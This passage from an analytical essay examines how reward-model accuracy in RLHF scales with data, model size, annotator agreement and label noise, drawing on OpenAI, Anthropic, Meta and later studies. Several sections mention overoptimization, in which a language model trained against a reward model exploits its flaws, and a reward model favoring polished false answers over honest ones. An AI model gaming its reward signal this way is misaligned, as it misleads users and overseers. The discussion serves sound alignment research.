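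How to interpret the 66.5% depends on that variation. If every news pair split labelers 79 to 21, the reward model picked the majority preference on about 78% of pairs. If labelers were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, it picked the preferred summary on nearly all the unanimous pairs. The news data don't show which case is closer to the truth, because the standard error on the vote is nearly 7 points.

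A much simpler predictor also did well on news. Always choosing the longer summary matched labelers 62.4% of the time, which covers three-quarters of the distance from chance to the reward model's score. On Reddit the same rule managed only 54% to 57%. (The main text of the study gives 62.4% as the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on news. The appendix lists 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the main text probably repeats the wrong entry.)

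### What five more points would cost

At 1.1 points per doubling of the data, gaining five more points would take about 4.5 doublings. That is 23 times the data, or some 1.5 million comparisons. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work. At that pace, 1.5 million would take one person about 60 years. At the rate of improvement from increasing model size, a model of about 46 billion parameters would gain the same five points from the existing labels.

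Even the figure of 1.5 million is probably too low. A straight line, continued far enough, passes any ceiling and eventually 100%, so the gain per doubling has to shrink. A more plausible curve has the form

$$\text{accuracy}(n)=C-b\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is the ceiling, and $b$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Each doubling then closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Suppose the ceiling is 80.5%, the reward model is at 70.8%, and the last doubling added 1.1 points. That doubling closed about 10% of the gap, so the next one adds 1.0 point and the one after it 0.9. Five points now take 6.7 doublings, or roughly 7 million comparisons. If the ceiling is 75%, no amount of data will add five points.

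The scaling experiment couldn't have detected this bend, because the curve just described rises by 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 points over the experiment's three doublings, and each accuracy in the table above is uncertain by one or two points. The order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer also changed the results enough that the researchers trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that scored best on development data.

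### A preference for length

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labelers and the reward models compare the versions before and after. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly matching people, who preferred it 84.1% of the time. The gap widened when the edit made the summary shorter, to 62.6% for the model against 76.4% for people.

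The appendix gives slightly different figures for edits that shortened the summary, 66.0% for the reward model and 76.2% for people, which narrows the gap from 14 points to 10. For edits that lengthened the summary, the reward model chose the improved version 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. The averages in the appendix imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so a bias toward longer summaries usually favored the improved version and barely showed in the overall score.

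Labelers also liked longer summaries. They preferred the output of the 6.7-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to the human-written summaries 70% of the time, and OpenAI reports that controlling for length reduced this to 65%. The reward model's preference for length therefore partly reflects the majority preference, but it favored length even where most people preferred the shorter text. More comparisons of the same kind may correct this only slowly, because choosing the longer summary gets most pairs right and few labels contradict it. A fivefold increase in parameters raised the rate at which the reward model chose shortening edits only from 63.6% to 66.0%.

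In other tests, the larger reward model scored an original summary higher than one with the participants' roles reversed about 97% of the time, so it was sensitive to small changes of meaning. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title repeated twice in a row only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Such mistakes are rare in ordinary validation data but become common once a language model is trained to raise the score. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization against an earlier version of the reward model.

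### Later tests on the same comparisons

OpenAI released the data, and other groups have used it to test the original result with new networks. The released files contain 92,858 training comparisons, more than the published count. At 1.1 points per doubling, the extra labels would add about half a point.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole procedure with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a single learning rate throughout and trained each size with four random seeds. Validation accuracy again rose with model size. They attribute the lower accuracy on validation data to unfamiliar combinations of summary sources, a cause of error unrelated to annotators. The training comparisons cover 47 combinations, while the validation comparisons cover 241, many of them new to the reward model.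 Memorization is an unlikely explanation because the models were trained on each comparison only once.

Changing the form of the predictor also helped. *SLiC-HF* (2023) compared two versions of T5-XXL, a network with 11 billion parameters, on the validation labels. An ordinary reward model, which scores each summary separately, reached 71.34% accuracy. A model that read both summaries together and picked one reached 73.23%. By the 2020 slope, getting the same gain from more data would take more than three times as many comparisons. The ordinary reward model had therefore not reached the limit set by its labels, even though its accuracy was close to the 72% rate at which labelers agree.

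Two other experiments varied which comparisons the reward model learns from. Gleave and Irving used the reward model to select its own training pairs, while *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each with different levels of annotator agreement. People agree more on easy pairs, so selecting pairs by agreement changes both their content and the noise in their labels. To vary noise alone, researchers have to flip a known share of the labels on fixed pairs, or replace the annotators with a gold reward model, a fixed network whose scores define the true preference.

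## Three chat-assistant datasets: Anthropic, InstructGPT and Llama 2

Labelers can check a summary against the original post, but they usually have no such reference for a chatbot's career advice. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each collected comparisons for general-purpose assistants and reported how well reward models learned from them. The companies chose and instructed their annotators differently, and agreement rates also differed.

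### Anthropic's formula for accuracy

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and chose one to continue with. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others did "red-teaming", trying to provoke harmful output, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. They excluded the closest calls by dropping every comparison in which the worker gave the weakest available preference.

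They then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model first went through preference pretraining, which here meant training on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. On the helpfulness comparisons alone, accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}+0.007\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of human comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore score 72%.

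The paper doesn't name the base of the logarithm beside the formula. Later in the appendices, though, it converts Elo ratings with the factor $\log 10/400\approx 1/174$, which is correct only for natural logarithms. If the formula uses the same convention, doubling the comparisons adds $0.015\times\ln 2$, or about 1.0 percentage point, and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5. (Base-10 logarithms would make the gains 0.45 and 0.2 points.)

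The gain from data is almost the same as the 1.1 points in OpenAI's summarization study, even though the task and annotators were different. The gain from model size is much smaller than the 1.8 points found there. Anthropic's largest reward model had 4,000 times as many parameters as its smallest, and by the formula this added less than 6 points. Doubling the data helped as much as making the model 4.4 times larger.

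Noisier labels explain only a little of this difference. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, and noise in the test labels shrinks any measured improvement. But if every pair were equally contested, a drop in agreement from 73% to 63% would reduce a 1.8-point gain only to about 1.35 points. Preference pretraining may have given the small models a head start. Choosing the better chat reply may also take less careful reading than checking a summary against a post, in which case extra capacity would help less.

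For a 52-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 68.4% accuracy after 10,000 comparisons and 71.5% after 80,000. Five more points would take 28 times the data, or 2.2 million comparisons, even if accuracy kept rising by the same amount with each doubling. Anthropic tracked accuracy during a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, whereas OpenAI compared reward models trained on datasets of different sizes, so the two slopes of about one point per doubling don't measure quite the same thing.

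### Where the formula failed

Trends were less regular when Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons together, which they attribute to the red-teaming data coming from a distinct distribution. The two kinds of preference also conflict, because people want a detailed, obliging answer to a request for a recipe but the opposite to a request for help robbing a bank. So a reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models handled the mixture better. When the researchers gave the red-teaming comparisons ten times their normal weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

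The formula failed more clearly on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. Accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple trend fit. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may be related to the model that wrote the summaries, which had 6 billion parameters. If they are right, a reward model may need to be about as capable as the model that wrote a text to detect the flaws in it.

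OpenAI's scaling experiment covered almost exactly this range, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Its average gain of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore include an abrupt jump, and I don't expect the same slope to continue at larger sizes.

In the chat data, by contrast, no reward model was larger than the 52-billion-parameter models that wrote most of the replies, so there was little chance of observing a jump of this kind.

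### Low agreement and good calibration

Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time, partly because of how Anthropic recruited them. OpenAI had trained its summary labelers to match its researchers' judgment and dismissed those who differed too much. Anthropic instead let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the sophistication of their conversations. When Anthropic made that selection, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data.

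The agreement figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so its standard error is nearly 3 points. On this sample, the reward model agreed with crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. The largest reward model, though trained only on crowdworkers' labels, also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging over many labels could produce this result, but the sample is too small to show that such a slight difference is real.

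The accuracy ceiling depends on how often two crowdworkers agreed with each other, which Anthropic didn't publish. If researchers and crowdworkers had belonged to a single pool, 63% agreement would put the ceiling between 63% and 75.5%, and the formula's 72% would be near the top of that range. But the reward model scored several points lower on the 320 comparisons than on the full test set, so the sample was probably harder than average and the real ceiling is probably higher.

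Bai and colleagues also checked the reward models' calibration. They grouped pairs by the difference between the two scores a model assigned and compared its accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and models trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident.

Good calibration doesn't show that a reward model has reached its accuracy ceiling. Suppose the model gives one reply a 60% chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, and annotators choose that reply 60 times. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, the model has nothing left to learn. But the calibration plot would look the same if everyone agreed on every pair, preferring the model's favored reply in 60 and the other reply in 40, and then a better model could get all 100 right.

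Some of the reward model's errors came from what the crowdworkers overlooked. On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 86%, against a reported human average of 75%. Its three most confident mistakes all involved honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is a polished explanation with errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the polished reply much higher. The researchers hadn't expected the crowdworkers to check facts, and noticed that the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. More labels from the same people would reinforce this bias in the reward model.

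Bai and colleagues also tested how much a reward model's scores depend on the particular comparisons it was trained on. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the two to train a language model. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization. By the formula, halving the data lowers accuracy by only about one point, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is a weak guide to how reliable a reward model's scores will be once a language model is trained against it.

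### InstructGPT and labelers the reward model had never seen

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most prompts came from customers, and only about 4% asked for a summary. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The test measured how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they ranked replies as the researchers did. The soft cutoff for agreement was 75%.

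These labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make labelers agree more with each other. The paper doesn't explain why the unscreened group agreed more. The screened labelers may have weighed more considerations, since OpenAI had looked for people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The two groups may also have judged pairs of different difficulty. The ceiling implied by the bounds is between 72.6% and 83.6% for the screened group and between 77.3% and 86.9% for the unscreened group.

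To test whether a reward model learns preferences that people share, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labelers with 69.6%.

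The reward model's accuracy fell from 22.4 points above chance to 19.6 on labelers whose data it was not trained on, so it kept about seven-eighths of its advantage over guessing. This is strong evidence that it had not mainly learned the habits of particular labelers.

The small cross-validation gap shows that the average preference is stable from one group of labelers to another, while the agreement rate shows how far individuals depart from that average. A reward model's training input doesn't include who made each choice, so the model learns something close to the group's average preference, and the gap can be small even when individuals disagree. Suppose every pair splits the whole pool 84 to 16, with different people in the minority each time. A model that learned the majority preference from 32 labelers would predict the other eight equally well, so the gap would be zero, yet any two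 labelers would still disagree on 27% of pairs.

By Anthropic's formula, adding 2.8 points would take about 6.5 times as many comparisons. If a developer's labelers differ from its users as much as these groups differed from each other, labels from the users could be more useful than a much larger number from the original labelers.

A chatbot's users probably differ more than the 40 labelers did, since the labelers all worked from the same instructions and could ask the same researchers questions. Among the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned the model to the labelers' preferences, as shaped by the researchers' instructions, and make no claim about human values in general.

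InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,207 training prompts. Four replies yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the dataset contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. These pairs overlap heavily, so a ranking of nine replies contains at most $\log_2(9!)\approx 18.5$ bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could contain. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass because the same reply appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step. Because of this overlap, the number of pairs alone is a poor basis for comparing datasets.

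OpenAI used only reward models with 6 billion parameters. A model with 175 billion could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reward models improve with each doubling of data or model size.

### Llama 2 and the strength of a preference

Meta collected far more data. Its annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the chat model, and rated the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own kind of data.

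| Annotator's rating of the chosen reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than chance on pairs that annotators could barely tell apart. *Llama 2* attributes the drop in accuracy to subjectivity and to the subtle details that separate similar replies, and reports that annotators also agreed less on such pairs. It doesn't give an agreement rate for the comparisons.

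The top row probably contains errors that a better reward model could avoid. Meta's model gave the lower helpfulness score to one in five of the replies that annotators called significantly better, although people agree most on these pairs. Meta raised accuracy on them from 79.1% to 80.7% without new labels by changing the training loss to require a larger score difference where the annotator had expressed a stronger preference. However, the same annotator chose the better reply and rated how much better it was, so an annotator who misread a reply could have marked the wrong one as significantly better.

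Without training on these labels, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched Meta's helpfulness labels 58.6% of the time when asked to choose the better answer. That is about two-thirds of the way from chance to the 63.2% achieved by a reward model trained on Meta's data.

### The same reward model on different pairs

Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons and 72.0% on Anthropic's. Its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 80.0% across six test sets. The model was the same each time, so these differences must come from the comparisons and the people who labeled them.

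Part of the gap arises because Anthropic had removed the weakest preferences, whereas Meta kept them. If a quarter of Meta's helpfulness pairs fell in the lowest category of preference strength, leaving them out would raise accuracy from 63.2% to about 66%.

The same reward model scored 75.5% on OpenAI's summarization comparisons, above the 72% to 73% rate at which OpenAI's labelers agreed. This fits the conclusion that the ceiling for those comparisons is higher than the agreement rate. But Meta's collection included 176,625 of them, almost twice the number in OpenAI's released training file, so some of the test posts may also have appeared in training.

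Meta's safety data show more directly how the mix of pairs affects accuracy, because *Llama 2* gives the share of each kind. The chosen reply was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The safety reward model's accuracy on these groups was 94.3%, 56.9% and 59.9%. The average weighted by share is 64.7%, almost exactly the reported figure. If half the pairs had paired a safe reply with an unsafe one, and the other two groups had kept the same ratio to each other, the same model would have scored about 76%.

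Meta's filtering also helped produce the 94.3%. The researchers excluded every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer reply. This removed labels that a reward model favoring safety would have failed to match.

### Better chat models, closer pairs

Meta sampled each new batch of replies from its latest chat models. As those models improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good replies. The share of pairs rated negligibly better or unsure rose sharply, and the share rated significantly better fell.

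Such a shift lowers accuracy even if neither the annotators nor the reward model changes. Moving 10% of the helpfulness pairs from the top category to the bottom one would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. Making up that loss would take almost six times as much data under Anthropic's formula.

The ceiling also falls. In the Bradley–Terry example where annotators agree 73% of the time, the ceiling is between 80% and 81%. If better chat models halve the typical difference between paired replies, the same annotators agree on only 61% of pairs, and the ceiling drops to about 70%. A new reward model could therefore learn more about people's preferences than its predecessor did and still score lower on the new pairs than its predecessor scored on the old ones.

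Bai and colleagues observed something similar within a single dataset. When they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Besides the closeness of the pairs, they suggest that judging sophisticated replies may take more ability, and that their data contained few such replies to learn from. Better models or better-chosen data could therefore reduce some of the decline. Meta's evaluations suggest that closeness also causes people to disagree. When three annotators compared chat models on a seven-point scale, their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower for closely matched models and higher when one model clearly won.

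*Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the chat model. That is plausible early on, when many replies are bad. Once most replies are good, a reward model that picks the best of several has to rank close alternatives, where single labels help it least.

Meta's researchers found that accuracy was still rising with more data when they stopped, and that larger models did better on the same amount. By then they had about 255 times as much data as in the first batch, or eight doublings, compared with three in OpenAI's summarization experiment. But the later batches also contained different kinds of replies. Meta held out 1,000 test comparisons from each batch, and it warns that a reward model quickly becomes less accurate on replies from newer chat models if it hasn't been trained on them. Part of the continued rise may therefore have come from training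 on the kinds of replies that appeared in the later tests, rather than from having more labels.

The agreement figures below compare different groups of people, and the accuracies come from response pairs of different difficulty, so a higher number in one row doesn't necessarily mean a better reward model.

| Source | Human comparisons | Largest reward model | Agreement | Accuracy | Gain per doubling |
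|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | 52 billion parameters | About 63%, researchers with crowdworkers | About 72% on helpfulness, from the formula | 1.0 point for data, 0.5 for parameters |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings, or 200,000 to 1.2 million overlapping pairs | 6 billion parameters | 72.6% among training labelers, 77.3% among held-out labelers | 72.4% on training labelers, 69.6% on new ones | Not measured |
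| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Up to 70 billion parameters | No rate given for the comparisons | 63.2% on helpfulness, 64.5% on safety | No figure given; accuracy still rising |

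## Public datasets cut down and deliberately mislabelled

The preference datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta differed in annotators, prompts and size, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) changed one thing at a time in four public datasets. They trained reward models on smaller and smaller portions of each dataset, then on copies with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in some pairs.

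The datasets ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. HH-RLHF is the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data. LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare chatbots. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. In UltraFeedback, language models wrote and ranked the responses, so its labels aren't human. Shen and colleagues built reward models on four networks. One had 350 million parameters, one had 1 billion, and two were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one of which was already tuned as a chat assistant.

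They compared the datasets on three measures. For effective sample size, they recorded the gain per doubling of the data and the share of the data that gave 95% of full-data accuracy. For noise invariance, they measured the share of peak accuracy that remained after flipping a given fraction of the training labels. For information content, they used a small network to turn each response into a vector and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair (1 means they point the same way). Pairs below 0.8 counted as "high information". Training on these instead of an equal number of random pairs often helped the smallest network but made little difference to the larger ones.

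### How far the datasets could shrink

On HH-RLHF, training on 10% to 25% of the comparisons gave 95% of the accuracy reached with the full dataset, depending on the network. PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. LMSYS is about the same size as PKU-SafeRLHF but needed a smaller share, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The 95% threshold is lenient. If accuracy on the full dataset is 70%, the threshold is 66.5%, and guessing gives 50%. Cutting a dataset to a tenth undoes 3.3 doublings, which at Anthropic's one point per doubling lowers accuracy by 3.3 points to 66.7%, just above the threshold. The HH-RLHF result therefore reflects the same slow improvement with more data as the earlier experiments, and doesn't show that learning stopped after the first tenth.

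The 7-billion-parameter networks gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller ones on every dataset. Prior exposure could explain this for the chat version of Llama 2, because Meta had tuned it partly on HH-RLHF. But the pattern also appeared on datasets released after Llama 2, and Shen and colleagues offer no other cause. A larger pretrained network probably represents more of the relevant features before it sees any comparisons, so the first few thousand raise its accuracy more and leave less to gain from later ones. A network closer to the accuracy ceiling would also gain less from each doubling.

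More data sometimes lowered scores on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. At every sample size, the UltraFeedback dataset gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Noisy test labels are an unlikely explanation, because *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) reports that RewardBench's creators removed wrongly labelled pairs by hand. Neither a simple value signal nor noisy labels would explain a score that falls as data grows. More likely, the extra comparisons fit the reward model more closely to one group's habits, some of which conflict with what the benchmark rewards. Bai and colleagues had seen an extreme case, in which a model trained mainly on one kind of preference did worse than chance on the other.

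### Random flips

The table gives the share of peak accuracy that remained when Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels.

| Network | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

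Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant and say performance begins to suffer at 30% to 40% flipped labels. But they report results as a percentage of peak accuracy, which makes the losses look smaller. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would score 71% on this scale. Keeping 95.4% of that peak means an accuracy of 66.8%, or 84% of the advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, means an accuracy of 55% and only about a quarter of the advantage. The table has no error bars, so the Llama 2 result may reflect one bad training run.

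In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test on all of HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs), flipping labels at several rates. Wu trained the smaller of the two networks, DeBERTa (86 million parameters), with five random seeds at each rate. Its accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance when half the labels were flipped, so it must have started at about 67%.

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Approximate accuracy |
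|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 67% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 66.5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 65% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 63% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50% |

Accuracy holds up because randomly flipping labels at a rate $\eta$ below one half doesn't change which response most labels favor. It only multiplies the majority's lead by $1-2\eta$. If annotators split 84 to 16 on a pair, flipping 30% of the labels makes the split about 64 to 36. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that fits the labels drops from 1.66 to 0.56. This drop doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher.

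The reward models behaved much as this formula predicts. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the flip rate rose. Calibration also improved. With 30% of labels flipped, the calibration error on RewardBench of a model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This doesn't mean the model was better, because a model that assigned 50% to every pair would have no calibration error. Wu estimates that the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The formula implies halving at a flip rate of 25% or lower, so Gemma's figure must also reflect how it was trained or how Wu fitted the curve.

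The ordering is less stable than the accuracy suggests. With 30% flips, DeBERTa's choice changed on 20.4% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because most of the changes cancelled out. The choice must have moved away from the human label on about 12.5% of pairs and toward it on about 8%. Some of these reversals would presumably also occur between two clean training runs.

### Errors that point the same way

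Suppose annotators prefer the shorter of two responses by 60 to 40. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, the shorter one still wins 54% of them. If annotators are instead careless 30% of the time and always pick the longer response when they are, the shorter one wins only $0.7\times0.6=42\%$. Carelessness changes fewer labels than random flipping (18% against 30%), but it reverses the result, and collecting more labels would only give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong preference.

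Software can introduce systematic errors too. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after release, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Randomly flipping labels can also strengthen an existing bias. In Wu's experiment, the network relied more on response length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

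Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to flip by margin instead of at random. Flipping the pairs with the highest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping those with the lowest margins nearly destroyed it. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If Wu ranked pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the lowest would mostly be pairs where the model scores the rejected response higher, and other researchers found that flipping such labels helps. If the ranking ignored the sign, the lowest pairs would be near-ties, whose labels carry little information, so flipping them should do little damage. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

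### Filtering by reward margin

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that flipping some of the labels in HH-RLHF made reward models more accurate. The researchers trained ten reward models on the dataset and, for each pair, averaged the margins by which they scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. The researchers then sorted the data by this average, cut it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models worse than chance, and the next two produced models at about chance. The gain in accuracy came from flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths.

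The method can't show that annotators got a quarter of the labels wrong. A reward model with 72% accuracy contradicts 28% of labels, whether the annotators or the model are wrong. And pairs selected because their labels contradict the model will naturally teach the opposite of what it learned. GPT-4 provides a partly independent check. It agreed with the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. It is hard to say what the correct label would be for one near-zero pair, in which the two replies to a request for a running routine are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

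In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a first reward model on all the HH-RLHF pairs set aside for the purpose. They ranked the pairs by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, regardless of which response the annotator chose, then kept the top 40% to 90% and trained again. This filter, called Preference Difference, removes pairs with close scores rather than pairs with suspect labels. Random subsets of the same sizes served as controls.

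The filter hardly changed accuracy on 1,000 test pairs, but it improved the language models trained against the reward models. GPT-4 compared their responses with the ones annotators had chosen in the dataset. Llama 2's responses won 80.1% of the time with a reward model trained on all the data, 89.8% with one trained on the top 60% of pairs, and 80.5% with one trained on the best random subset. The filter also raised Mistral's win rate from 64.3% to 75.0%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.8% to 69.9%. These are the best results from several cutoffs, so they probably overstate the gain somewhat. Keeping the closest pairs instead pushed the reward models' accuracy below 50%.

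Lin and colleagues justify the filter with a formula for the error that single labels add to the training loss. The derivation treats the chance that people prefer a response and the score gap as independent, although in the Bradley–Terry model each determines the other. Without that assumption, a pair with equal scores adds no error, so the formula gives no reason to drop near-ties, and the support for the filter comes from the experiments. The filter widens the reward model's score differences and leaves its accuracy about the same, which is roughly the reverse of what random flipping does. Reinforcement learning uses the size of those differences, which may be why the language models improved.

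Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, judging the language models trained on the results. In the most reliable method, six public reward models voted on each pair, and the researchers removed pairs where a majority contradicted the label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this raised the average score given by a separate gold reward model from 6.3 to 8.5. Flipping the same labels instead lowered it to 3.2. In another dataset, many of the suspect pairs they inspected had vague prompts and two poor responses, so changing the label would not fix them. *RLTHF* (2025), however, reports that flipping helped. It reversed the labels that a reward model contradicted, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of OpenAI's summarization data, and language models improved more when trained with the reversed labels than with the original ones.

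### What clean labels would be worth

The results of shrinking datasets are consistent with both explanations, because the last nine-tenths of a dataset would add little if either the value signal were simple or the labels were noisy.

The models' tolerance of flipped labels is more informative. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, matching the results from clean labels should take $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much data. Flipping 30% of the labels should therefore hurt about as much as discarding 84% of the data, or halving it 2.6 times. Wu's 4.5-point loss at 30% is then 1.7 points per halving, and the losses at 20% and 10% are 1.7 and 1.4 points per halving. These are close to the gains that other researchers measured by adding real comparisons, so the reward models seem to withstand flipped labels for the same reason they withstand smaller datasets, which is that many labels are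 redundant.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the benefit of removing the original label noise. If every pair were equally contested, Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would mean that a quarter of the original labels differ from the majority preference and that the accuracy ceiling is 75.5%. Perfectly clean training labels would then help as much as having about 3.8 times the data, or 1.9 doublings. At 1.7 points per doubling, that would raise DeBERTa's accuracy from 67% to between 70% and 71%, still well below the ceiling. On these numbers, label noise makes the reward model learn more slowly but isn't the main limit on its accuracy.

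This estimate depends on noise being spread evenly, but real disagreement is concentrated on close pairs. When annotators split 55 to 45, the original labels may have been too noisy for the reward model to learn the majority preference, in which case random flips had little left to damage. Clean labels might therefore help more on those pairs than the flipping experiments suggest. Lin and colleagues found that dropping close pairs doesn't lower accuracy, but that can't rule out a benefit from clean labels. Discarding a random half of the data would lower accuracy by only about one point, which is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 single labels. Measuring the benefit would require a test set on which the majority preference is known even for near-ties, and HH-RLHF has only one label per pair.

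## Simulated annotators with and without noise

Flipping labels in a human dataset adds a known amount of noise to the unknown amount already there. Researchers can't remove all the original noise because they don't know which labels depart from the majority preference. They avoid this problem by replacing the annotators with a large gold reward model, whose scores they treat as the true preference.

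A language model writes pairs of responses and the gold reward model scores them. For clean labels, the researchers always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen. For noisy labels, they flip a fixed share or draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. They then train smaller reward models on the labels alone and evaluate them against the gold scores. With clean labels, the accuracy ceiling is 100%. If noise makes learning curves flatten, the curves should not flatten when the labels are clean.

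### Overoptimization against a known preference

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they wanted. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier, so they went back to clean labels.

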